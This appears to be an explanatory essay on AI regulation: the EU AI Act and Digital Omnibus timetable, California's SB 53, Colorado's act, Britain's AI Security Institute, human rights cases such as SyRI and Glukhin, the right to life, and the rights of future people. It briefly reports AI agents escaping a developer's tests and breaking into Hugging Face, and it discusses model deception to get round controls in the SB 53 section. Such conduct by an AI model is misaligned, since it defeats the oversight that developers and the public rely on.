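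Concern about current harms can also be a reason to restrict open models. People use open image models to make fake sexual pictures of real women, and a developer cannot stop them once the weights are public. Campaigners against this abuse might agree with people who worry about AI-assisted pathogens that at least some models should not be open.

The two camps might agree to test every highly capable model for dangerous abilities before its developer publishes the weights, but somebody would still have to decide which results should prevent publication. Suppose a test suggests that a model raises an amateur's chance of making a deadly pathogen from one in a million to one in 100,000. Someone who multiplies that increase by the number of amateurs and the possible deaths would probably keep the weights private, while someone who thinks such estimates are little better than guesses might publish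 them.

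## How laws and public bodies have divided the two

A legislature can write one set of rules for biased hiring software and another for models that might help someone make a pathogen, without deciding which danger matters more. The European Union has done this in a single law, and American states have used separate laws. These laws put duties mostly on companies, whereas the Council of Europe's convention on AI binds countries.

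### Two sets of duties in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 attaches some duties to the purpose a system serves and others to the capability of the model underneath.

The first set covers "high-risk" uses. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a note for businesses, lists recruitment, credit checks, insurance pricing, education, law enforcement and migration among them. The act's own list also includes systems that help authorities decide who receives welfare benefits, so it covers the software that stopped the woman's payments. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts its name on it. The provider must check its training data for bias, keep technical records, test the system's accuracy and design it so that a person can oversee it. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign competent people to oversee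 it. Public bodies must also assess how the system could affect people's rights before using it.

The second set covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, that pose a "systemic risk". The European Commission presumes that a model does so if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, though it is reviewing this threshold. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, an unofficial copy of the provision, the provider must do four things:

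- test the model, including by attacking it to find its weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and the computers that run it against intruders.

Both sets of rules can apply to one product. Suppose a small firm builds a hiring tool on a leading developer's most capable model, and a supermarket uses the tool to rank applicants. The developer has to deal with systemic risks from the model, the small firm has to check its tool for bias, and the supermarket has to make sure someone oversees the rankings. None of these companies has to choose between current harms and long-term risks, although the authorities that supervise them may have to.

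In July 2026 the EU changed the timetable with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main dates are now as follows:

| What triggers the duty | Who owes it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices, such as social scoring and scraping the internet for facial images | Providers and deployers | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Systemic risk from the most capable general-purpose models | Model providers | Since 2 August 2025; the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026 |
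| Fake intimate images of real people and child sexual abuse material | Providers and deployers | Since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit, benefits and policing | Providers and deployers | From 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts | Providers and deployers | From 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

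### Fundamental rights and systemic risk

The act's definition of systemic risk covers more than catastrophes. The European Commission's *Article 3* includes actual or foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, as well as to public health, safety, security and society as a whole. The risk must also be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Discrimination does not clearly meet this condition. If a leading model systematically ranks applicants from one ethnic group lower, and thousands of products use it, the harm is large. But much weaker models discriminate too, so the developer could argue that the problem is not specific to advanced capabilities.

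The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, shows how this works out in practice. It is voluntary. Developers can follow it to demonstrate that they comply with the act until formal technical standards exist, and those who don't sign have to show the Commission some other adequate method. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk, and everyone who signs that chapter must examine four risks:

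1. help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
2. loss of control;
3. cyberattacks;
4. harmful manipulation of people on a large scale.

Early drafts also named large-scale discrimination. The final version includes fundamental rights in a more general list of things that developers must consider when they look for further systemic risks. A developer therefore has to ask whether its model threatens rights, but it can stop there if it concludes that the threat isn't systemic. It must analyse loss of control in any case.

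This arrangement was defensible in 2025 because discrimination usually depends on how somebody uses a model, and the high-risk rules were supposed to address it at the point of use from August 2026. It is harder to defend now that those rules will start 16 months later than planned.

The systemic-risk rules also have gaps. The act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An intrusion like the one into the Australian Medicare portal might not qualify, since nobody has found that patients' records were exposed. The act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that developers use only for research before putting them on the market, but Article 55 requires providers to address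 risks from a model's development. It is unclear how far these duties apply to an agent that escapes while its developer is still testing it, as happened at OpenAI in July.

### Why the high-risk duties slipped

The first provisions of the EU's AI Act to apply were bans on present abuses, which according to Legal 500 carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The act sets a lower maximum, €15 million or 3%, for breaches of the rules on general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models already face fines, while companies selling hiring software have another year. Because the bans applied earlier still, this gap doesn't show that the EU prioritises catastrophic risks.

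In the Omnibus, the European Union gives two reasons for the delay. The technical standards meant to tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise them. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* reports that Joerg Heidrich, an IT lawyer, thinks the original date was practically impossible to meet. These delays would also explain why the systemic-risk duties stayed on schedule. Those duties apply to far fewer companies, which could use the Code of Practice instead of finished standards, and the Commission supervises those companies itself, so it didn't have to wait for 27 national governments.

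The Omnibus was also a response to demands from industry and part of a wider effort to make Europe more competitive by simplifying its laws, according to Caroli (2026) in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*. The hardest negotiations were over AI in products such as machinery, toys and medical devices. The European Parliament wanted to take all of these out of the act, arguing that other laws already regulated them heavily. In the end, only machinery was taken out, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law by August 2028.

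The choice of fixed dates is evidence that legislators did not simply want the duties to disappear. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Commission had proposed to start the countdown to the duties only once it confirmed that standards and other tools were ready. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, rejected this. Under the Commission's plan, people who wanted more delay would have had a reason to keep the standards unfinished. With fixed dates they gain much less from doing so, although the EU could amend the law again.

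Late standards and pressure from business are enough to explain the delay, and neither requires anyone to have decided that extinction deserves more of regulators' time than discrimination. Still, a delay can reflect priorities. There would have been less reason to postpone if governments had hired more staff for their supervisory authorities in 2024, and the people harmed by the delay had no part in causing it.

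The delay can leave people without the act's high-risk protections for longer than 16 months, because the act mostly exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin. Suppose a company first sells a hiring tool in November 2027. It can still sell identical copies in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Under the original timetable, the tool would have been exempt only if the company had started selling it before August 2026. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so a welfare agency could keep using an old scoring system outside these rules until then. Data protection and discrimination law still protect the woman whose payments stopped in the meantime, but she has to discover the problem herself or find a regulator willing to look for it.

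### What the Omnibus added

The law that delayed protection against some current harms also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It was not in the Commission's original proposal. Caroli attributes it to the sexual deepfakes, which she puts in the millions, that Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, generated the previous winter.

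A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system intended for this purpose, or if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from its system and it has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. A user breaks the ban only by trying to make the forbidden material, so a photographer who retouches landscapes with a badly protected image generator does not break it.

The rule affects open models. According to the recitals, the explanatory part of the law, a provider must anticipate ways around its safeguards that need no significant technical modification. Its duties regarding misuse after release depend partly on how it released the system. A developer that publishes its model's weights therefore can't ignore simple workarounds, but the recitals do not seem to require it to stop a skilled user from retraining the model. This is a compromise between banning open models and leaving their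 developers with no responsibility.

Another change is meant to reduce discrimination but may weaken privacy. A company that wants to know whether its software discriminates by ethnicity may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which privacy law protects. The original act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The Omnibus extends this permission to other providers and to deployers, if no other data will do and they delete the sensitive data afterwards. Caroli reports that civil society groups objected to the extra data collection. Both sides were defending people whom AI affects now, and long-term risk was not at issue.

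The Omnibus also extended the AI Office's supervision to AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines and, with some exceptions, to chatbots and other systems made by the same corporate group as their underlying general-purpose model. The same officials may therefore have to investigate both sexual deepfakes and a loss of control. The recitals call on the Commission to give the office enough permanent expert staff. If it doesn't, the two kinds of work could compete for resources inside the office, as the distraction argument describes, even though the law keeps the two sets of duties separate.

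### The American states

American states have usually put the two concerns in different statutes. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers catastrophic risk and applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. All developers above the computing threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days.

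SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few specified causes, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. These thresholds are far below societal collapse or extinction, so a person can support the law without believing in either risk. The definition does not cover a company that wrongly rejects 100,000 job applicants.

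The reporting duty is narrower than one might expect after the summer of 2026. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get round controls can also count, but only in some circumstances and if the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so a developer's duty to report a similar event might depend on how lawyers interpret "deceptive".

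New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 address catastrophic risk. The New York law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours.

An act that Colorado's legislature passed in 2024 required both the developers of AI and the businesses using it to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It covered AI that plays a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. A person who received an unfavourable decision was to get the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and, where feasible, an appeal to a human. In August 2025, before the act had taken effect, legislators moved its start date from February to June 2026.

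In 2026 California also banned employers from leaving a decision to fire someone entirely to AI. A decision about a single worker triggers the ban, regardless of the model's capability.

### The British institute's new name

Britain has no comparable AI statute, but in November 2023 its government launched the AI Safety Institute, promising that the institute would examine every kind of risk, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to a complete loss of control over AI. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would also set up a team with the interior ministry to study criminal misuse.

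This is the clearest case of a public body dropping a current harm to concentrate on other problems, but those problems included fraud and child sexual abuse, which are also current harms. The government was separating security from discrimination, and it grouped long-term risks with ordinary crime.

The institute tests models and does research. It was never a regulator, so even under its old name it could not have ordered a welfare agency to stop using a biased score. Britain's equality and data protection regulators kept their powers, but people worried about discrimination lost access to some of the government's best technical experts. This may matter a good deal if the regulators can't afford to hire their own.

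### Whether one concern displaces the other

California has not consistently passed laws on catastrophic risk while neglecting current harms, the pattern one would expect if concern about the first were crowding out the second. In 2024 Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risk, and two weeks later vetoed a bill that would have restricted the use of AI to manage and dismiss workers. A ban on firing decisions made by AI alone followed in 2026.

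The number of organisations each law affects better explains the uneven progress. SB 53's main duties fall on a handful of very rich developers, several of which had already published safety plans voluntarily. Colorado's act affected banks, landlords, hospitals and employers across the state, all of which had reasons to ask for changes or delay. Newsom similarly objected that the 2025 workplace bill required notices from any business using even harmless tools. The EU's high-risk rules are also broad, and they were the ones delayed. Laws against discrimination may therefore be harder to pass and to bring into force on time, even where nobody is worried about extinction.

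Narrow bans on current harms have moved quickly. The EU's ban on fake intimate images, for example, came less than a year after the Grok scandal. Most companies lose nothing from such a ban, and the victims are easy to identify. Advocates of faster protection for people like the welfare claimant might learn more from the campaign for that ban than from opposing laws on catastrophic risk, since defeating SB 53 would not have brought Colorado's act into force any sooner.

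## What human rights law requires for people alive today

The welfare claimant does not have to wait for the EU's high-risk rules before she can complain about her score. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. It already binds every member of the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. The right is not absolute, and judges who hear a complaint about an intrusive system ask:

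1. whether a law allows the intrusion, and is clear enough for people to foresee how officials will use it;
2. whether the intrusion has a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime or protecting the country's economic well-being;
3. whether it is necessary, meaning that it meets a "pressing social need" and nothing milder would do;
4. whether it is proportionate, so that the benefit justifies the intrusion and there are safeguards against abuse.

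The state must satisfy the judges on every point, though in practice they often assess the last two together. If the software also treats ethnic groups differently, Article 14 requires an objective and reasonable justification, and judges hardly ever accept one for a difference based only on ethnic origin.

### The SyRI judgment

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) was a Dutch system for detecting fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. It was separate from the tax authority's scoring system in the childcare benefits scandal. Social affairs ministry officials devised SyRI in 2014, and four local authorities used it to list suspects (DutchNews.nl, *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law*, 2020). The system applied risk models to personal data from many public databases and produced a "risk alert" when someone's records looked suspicious (Asser Institute, 2020).

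In March 2018 several civil society groups and two private individuals sued the Dutch state over SyRI, and a trade union confederation later joined them. The American Society of International Law reports that Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty, told the court that SyRI threatened human rights, especially those of the poorest.

The claimants won in February 2020. The Hague District Court accepted that fighting fraud was a proper aim, but held that the law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and people's private lives, because the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The state had kept the risk model secret, so neither the people it scored nor the judges could check how it worked. The court declared that the SyRI legislation had no binding effect.

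The claimants did not have to prove that the model discriminated, which would have been nearly impossible without seeing it. Instead, the judges held the secrecy against the state. The same approach would help the welfare claimant, who may not know why her score was high. But the judges ruled against the legislation only "in its current form", so the government could still try again with a more open system.

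### Glukhin v. Russia

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who was facing up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. The police found pictures of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel, worked out who he was within days, and arrested him at an underground station. He said the officers told him that facial recognition cameras had identified him.

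A Moscow court fined a man 20,000 roubles, about €283, for demonstrating alone with a cardboard figure without notifying the authorities. Russians may demonstrate alone without notice unless they use a "quickly (de)assembled object", and the court decided that the figure was one because it had a prop.

*Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) was the European Court of Human Rights' first judgment on facial recognition, according to Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez's *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights*. The police files did not mention the technology, but the judges accepted that officers had used it, partly because they had identified Glukhin so quickly. The judges also doubted that Russian law set clear enough limits on its use, but they decided the case on necessity. Glukhin had protested peacefully and without causing disruption, and had only failed to give notice of his protest.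 Using such an intrusive technology to find him met no pressing social need, and it could discourage other people from protesting. The Court unanimously found violations of his rights to private life and to freedom of expression.

Cocito (2024) criticises the Court for calling facial recognition highly intrusive in *Glukhin v. Russia* without finding it incompatible with human rights. The Court required detailed rules and strong safeguards, especially for live recognition. A government that wrote such rules and used the cameras only to find people suspected of violence might well win a similar case. A ban on facial recognition in public places will therefore have to come from a legislature.

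Both cases concerned systems that the state itself used. If a private lender had scored the welfare claimant, she would have had to argue that the state had failed to protect her from the lender, and judges give governments more latitude on that question.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

A newer treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, would add duties specific to AI. The Council of Europe (2024) opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and countries outside Europe can also join.

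Article 16 requires each state to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must reflect how severe and probable the possible effects are. They must also include monitoring throughout a system's life and, where appropriate, testing before first use. Each state must also assess whether it needs a moratorium or a ban on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights. A government that assessed whether to ban live facial recognition and decided against it would have complied with this duty.

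Article 16 covers "potential" effects, so it could apply to a catastrophe that has never happened. But the negotiators did not mention extinction or loss of control, and a government that thinks the probability is close to zero could comply by doing very little. Article 14 of the new convention is more useful to the welfare claimant. It requires states to make sure that people whose rights an AI system has violated can get enough information to contest the decision, but only as far as the state's other international obligations require a remedy.

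The convention has large exceptions. National defence is outside its scope, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still comply with human rights law. Each state may either apply the convention's obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU has declared that it will apply the obligations to companies through its AI Act, so the delay to the act's high-risk rules also delays part of what the EU would do under the convention. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for private companies and national security to limit the treaty's effect.

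There is also an exception for research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and an agent that can reach the internet and get into other people's computers could plausibly violate someone's privacy. A state could therefore decide that the exception does not apply to that kind of testing, but the wording leaves room to disagree.

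The convention is not yet binding. According to LexBlog, it will enter into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Only the EU, which is not a Council of Europe member, had ratified it, in May. Four more ratifications are needed, at least three of them from member states.

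Portfolio's Hungarian article *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) suggests that governments hesitate to ratify because signing improves their reputation straight away, whereas ratification may require a vote in parliament and new laws. Once the convention is in force, a conference of its parties will also begin to interpret it and monitor what they do. Until then, signatories only have to avoid defeating the convention's purpose.

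### The right to life and catastrophic risk

Existing treaties may already require more. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They base this on the right to life, which people alive today hold under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and under regional treaties. Their argument has roughly these steps:

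1. States must protect people's lives as well as refrain from killing them, and this includes protecting them from private companies.
2. The duty covers threats that are reasonably foreseeable, even if they are years away.
3. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty about a serious or irreversible danger does not excuse a failure to act.
4. Many experts think that advanced AI could cause human extinction, which would be irreversible.
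5. States must therefore regulate the development of AI to reduce this danger.

Human rights law clearly requires states to protect the lives of people alive today. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people living nearby, and the European Court of Human Rights later held Turkey responsible for failing to protect them. The court has also applied this duty to natural disasters, so the duty would not depend on whether a person or an escaped AI system was causing the harm.

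A bigger difficulty is that most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill live outside the country where the developer works. Druzin and colleagues rely on a 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights that a state can be responsible for serious damage that activities on its territory cause abroad. That opinion was about environmental damage. The United States denies that the Covenant binds it outside its territory, and China has never ratified it. Druzin and colleagues answer that the right to life is also customary law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have joined. The ban on arbitrary killing is well established as customary law, but a duty to regulate a technology whose risks are uncertain is much less so.

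### How soon a threat must be

For the second step, Druzin and colleagues rely mainly on General Comment 36, the 2019 guidance on the right to life from the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant. The committee's general comments are influential but not binding. According to this one, states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" and can violate the right to life even if nobody dies.

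The European Court set a stricter test in *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998). A teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil shot the boy and killed his father, and the family argued that the police should have stopped him. The Court held that the police fail in their duty only if they knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to particular people's lives, and the family lost on this point. A disaster that may never happen would not meet that test.

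Druzin and colleagues reply that *Osman* covers protecting particular targets from a criminal, and that a broader duty applies to dangerous activities that threaten the public. European judges have indeed required governments to supervise such activities before anything goes wrong. But the two lines of cases partly overlap. In the rubbish tip case, the judges also found that officials should have known of a real and immediate risk, because experts had warned them about the methane two years earlier.

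Druzin and colleagues also cite as a precedent *Billy v. Australia*, which the Human Rights Committee decided in 2022. A group of Torres Strait Islanders complained that Australia was doing too little to protect them from rising seas, which could make their islands uninhabitable in 10 to 15 years. Druzin and colleagues point out that the committee was willing to consider a threat that far off. It rejected the islanders' right-to-life claim because it thought Australia still had time to protect or relocate them, but it found that Australia had violated other rights, including their right to enjoy their culture.

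The case therefore supports the view that a threat need not be imminent, but it also shows how a complaint about a distant threat can fail. A government could argue that it still has time to deal with advanced AI. That argument is weaker than Australia's, because nobody could move eight billion people to safety, and people might not be able to correct a loss of control over AI once it had happened.

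Since the summer of 2026, a government can no longer say that it had no reason to expect AI agents to escape from a developer's tests. That is only one part of the threat, and experts still disagree about whether an escaped system could kill everyone. In the *Billy* case, by contrast, nobody doubted that rising water can make an island uninhabitable.

### Strong and weak precaution

The precautionary principle is meant to address this gap in the evidence. It developed in environmental law in the 1980s, and the best-known version is in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under that version, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to prevent environmental degradation.

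Lawyers disagree about how much the precautionary principle requires. Suppose a company wants to release a model that some biologists think could help an amateur make a deadly pathogen, while others doubt it. In its weak form, the principle allows the government to restrict the release before the biologists agree. In its strong form, it requires the government to act. A still stronger version reverses the burden of proof, so the company may not release the model until it has shown that the model is safe.

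Druzin and colleagues defend the strong form. They also think it logical to put the burden of proof on AI developers, who know most about their own products, but admit that this version lacks enough international support. The International Court of Justice refused to reverse the burden in a 2010 dispute over pulp mills. For general-purpose AI, reversing the burden might amount to a ban, because nobody can test a model for every possible use.

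The weak form has much better legal support. The World Trade Organization's appeal judges have held that a government protecting health may rely on a respected minority of scientists. A country that restricted imports of a powerful AI model could use similar reasoning against a trading partner's complaint, though this would show only that the country was allowed to act, not that it had to.

Legal support for a duty of precaution is mixed. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a "trend" towards treating precaution as customary law and connected precaution to states' duty of due diligence. In 2024 the full tribunal said that states "must apply the precautionary approach" to marine pollution from greenhouse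 gases. Some scholars think precaution applies only to the environment, but the EU's courts have extended it to public health and consumer safety. The duty is therefore easiest to establish in the EU, which already has an AI Act, and harder for the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are.

Human rights bodies have also used precaution mostly for environmental dangers. General Comment 36 endorses it in a passage on climate change and environmental degradation. The European Court relied on it in *Tătar v. Romania*, an industrial pollution case about the right to private and family life rather than the right to life. In the cases about the right to life, everyone knew that methane can explode, and the uncertainty was about what officials should have done. By contrast, Druzin and colleagues themselves put AI among the risks where scientists disagree about whether the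 threat exists.

Another part of General Comment 36 may be a closer precedent. The committee wrote that states must stop weapons of mass destruction from spreading, including to private groups, because such weapons can destroy life on a catastrophic scale. A state that ignored evidence that a chatbot could help terrorists make a pathogen would neglect a danger much like the one the committee described. This more directly supports a duty to deal with AI-assisted weapons than a duty to prevent loss of control.

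### The cost-benefit objection

The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that regulating AI to prevent extinction would be a mistake. In his view, AI's benefits are certain and large, while experts disagree about whether there is any existential risk, so regulators should wait until they know more. His objection draws on Cass Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear*, which criticises strong precaution as paralysing. Almost any policy, including doing nothing, carries some risk of serious harm, so a rule against taking such risks would forbid every option.

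Druzin and colleagues reply that "cost-effective" in the Rio Declaration does not mean that every measure must pass a cost-benefit test. If two safeguards reduce a risk equally, but one costs €10 million and the other €50 million, cost-effectiveness requires the government to choose the cheaper one. A cost-benefit test would also ask whether the reduction is worth €10 million. They add that Sunstein himself makes an exception for possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, for which he recommends a large margin of safety.

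This is a good reply to the claim that governments should do nothing until the experts agree. It does not settle how large the margin should be, or what to do when precaution would lead to deaths. Druzin and colleagues note that UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, has encouraged states to use AI to protect the right to life, for example against disease. A moratorium that delayed a cancer treatment by five years would also threaten lives. Compulsory incident reporting poses no comparable threat, and it would give regulators some of the knowledge that McGinnis wants them to wait for.

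### What the duty would require

Even if every earlier step holds, a duty to regulate would let governments choose from a wide range of rules. The European Court lets states decide how to protect life, as long as they have laws and authorities that effectively deter threats to it. For dangerous activities, those laws must cover matters such as licensing, security and supervision. A judge could use this standard against a country that let companies test highly capable agents with no oversight, but would be much less likely to order a moratorium or to prefer one kind of licence over another.

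Druzin and colleagues deliberately leave the form of regulation open. They argue that existing laws do not address extinction, but this is less true now than when they wrote. Developers who follow the EU's Code of Practice must examine loss of control, and California's SB 53 requires the largest companies to publish plans for reducing catastrophic risk. The EU could cite its rules as evidence that it is meeting its duty, and a complainant would then have to show that those rules were seriously inadequate.

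Governments have other duties that do not depend on a judge choosing the right rules. If an AI system killed people without causing extinction, the state would have to investigate and hold those responsible to account. Druzin and colleagues argue that developers who went ahead despite a grave risk should bear more responsibility, even if they could not predict exactly what their system would do. They also argue that precaution requires states to cooperate. In 2001 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about the risks of a nuclear fuel plant because "prudence and caution" required it. If the American government had known of the Medicare breach, a similar duty for AI would have entitled Australia to hear about it sooner.

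Existing law supports fairly well a duty on states to assess the dangers of highly capable AI and to supervise companies whose systems have already escaped control. Support for a specific duty to prevent extinction is much weaker. Courts have come closest to recognizing such a duty in climate cases, where the science is far more settled than it is for AI.

### Human rights as limits on AI systems

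All these duties fall on states. In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) propose that human rights should also limit what AI systems themselves may do. Negative rights protect people from interference, as the right to life protects them from being killed. Positive rights entitle people to something, such as an education. Bajgar and Horenovsky use only negative rights because they think fulfilling positive rights is mainly the state's job.

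Under their proposal, an international convention would list the protected rights, and a court-like body would decide whether an action violated them. Developers would train AI systems to predict those decisions. Before acting, an AI system would check its plans and discard any that it predicted the body would rule a violation. The paperclip machine could still make paperclips, but it would have to reject any plan to kill its owners or steal their neighbours' steel.

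The constraint is separate from the system's goal, so developers would not have to agree on everything people value. It could also appeal to both sides of the dispute over priorities, because the same rights protect people from both discrimination and extinction. Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest it could be the kind of incompletely theorised agreement that Stix and Maas recommend.

They describe the proposal as a partial solution and do not claim to know how to build it. It would be difficult partly because applying rights such as privacy requires judgement. The police may use a suspect's photograph in a murder inquiry, but they were not entitled to use facial recognition to find Glukhin. The SyRI case took almost two years, and a system choosing between thousands of plans would have to predict such rulings almost instantly. Even a system that could predict rulings would not necessarily obey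 them.

Bajgar and Horenovsky want to begin with rights that already have wide support, such as the rights to life and property, because countries are more likely to accept and enforce rules based on them. For the same reason, they leave out future generations, animals and digital minds for now. They say in a footnote that this reflects the current consensus, not a view about who ought to have rights. An AI system built on these rules would reject a plan to poison a city's water today, but it might accept a plan to bury the poison in containers that will leak in 150 years, because no one it would hurt has been born yet.

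## Whether people who do not yet exist can have rights

Hardly anyone would defend burying poison in containers that will leak in 150 years, but philosophers disagree about whether doing so would violate anybody's rights. Their answers depend partly on what they think a right is for, and there are two main theories about that.

On the will theory, a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty. If Ben owes Anna €100, she can insist on the money, give him another month or cancel the debt. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart is the theory's best-known defender. Partridge (1990), in *On the Rights of Future Generations*, quotes his principle that a right gives its holder a moral justification for limiting another person's freedom "and for determining how he should act". On the interest theory, a right protects an interest important enough to put other people under a duty. A baby cannot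 demand or waive anything, but on this theory it still has a right not to be beaten, because beating hurts it.

The will theory makes rights of the unborn hard to defend. If we bury poison that will hurt people not yet born, those people cannot forbid us to bury it or give us permission. By the time they are born, whoever buried it will be dead, and they will have no duty left to control. A will theorist might make an exception for states, which outlive their officials. If a state buried the poison, people born later could demand that the same state clean it up, but they would never have had control over the decision to bury it.

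The interest theory avoids this problem because people living in 150 years will have an interest in not being poisoned, and we can already harm that interest. Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, argued that the beings who can have rights are those who have, or can have, interests. The Taj Mahal cannot have rights because nothing is good or bad for the building itself, though its caretakers may have a duty to preserve it. A trustee who looks after money left to a dog, by contrast, is protecting the dog's own welfare. Future people are more like the dog than the building because they will have interests, although unlike the dog they do not exist yet.

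### The non-existence objection

Some philosophers think that this exception is decisive. Wilfred Beckerman and Joanna Pasek wrote in 2001 that unborn people "simply cannot have anything". Richard De George thought the point followed from the present tense of the verb "to have", and Ruth Macklin argued that only actual people can have rights, whereas future generations consist of possible people. Griffith, in *The Rights of Future Persons and the Ontology of Time*, quotes all of them and sets out the reasoning they share, which is roughly this:

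1. To have a right is to have something.
2. Someone who does not exist cannot have anything.
3. Future people do not exist.
4. So future people have no rights now.

Mises Review quotes Beckerman comparing talk of unborn people's rights to praising X's fantastic collection of CDs and then admitting that there isn't any X. Project Syndicate's *The Myth of Inter-generational Justice* likewise argues that unborn people have no rights, just as they have no legs, hair or taste for Mozart, but says morality still limits what we may do to their interests.

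The argument looks valid, but its conclusion is only about the present. Suppose a man hides a bomb under a school, set to explode in a hundred years, and it kills thirty children. Beckerman and Pasek discuss a similar bomb with a delay of two hundred years. They agree that it would harm people, but deny that it would violate anyone's right not to be harmed, because the victims did not exist when somebody planted it. They still think planting it would be unacceptable. In their view, our moral obligation to consider future people's interests is humanitarian, not one of justice.

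This verdict is harder to accept when the delay is short. Partridge imagines a landowner who leaves an abandoned mineshaft uncovered, and asks whether a man who could fall into it eight years later has any more right to safety than his child, who will be six by then. Similarly, a bomb with an eight-year timer might kill a teacher and a six-year-old pupil. If Beckerman and Pasek are right, planting the bomb violated the teacher's rights but not the pupil's. They could reply that the bomber violated the pupil's rights later, by leaving the bomb in place after the pupil was born. That reply implies that the pupil would have no complaint if the bomber had died the day after planting it, which is hard to believe.

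### Interests that are sure to arise

Feinberg answers the objection by arguing that we can protect an interest before anyone has it. The law already does this for unborn children. An unborn child can inherit property if it is later born alive, and can sue after birth for injuries that someone negligently caused before it. Feinberg compares this to fencing a flower bed long before anything blooms. Future generations are much further off than a child in the womb, but he thinks their existence is just as certain in the normal course of events. He calls their rights "contingent" because they depend on these people coming into existence.

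But Feinberg also says that future people have no interests now, only interests they are sure to have later, so it is unclear in what sense they already have rights. Even in his legal example, the child sues after birth. Someone who accepts the non-existence objection could agree that we should protect those later interests today and still deny that future people already have rights.

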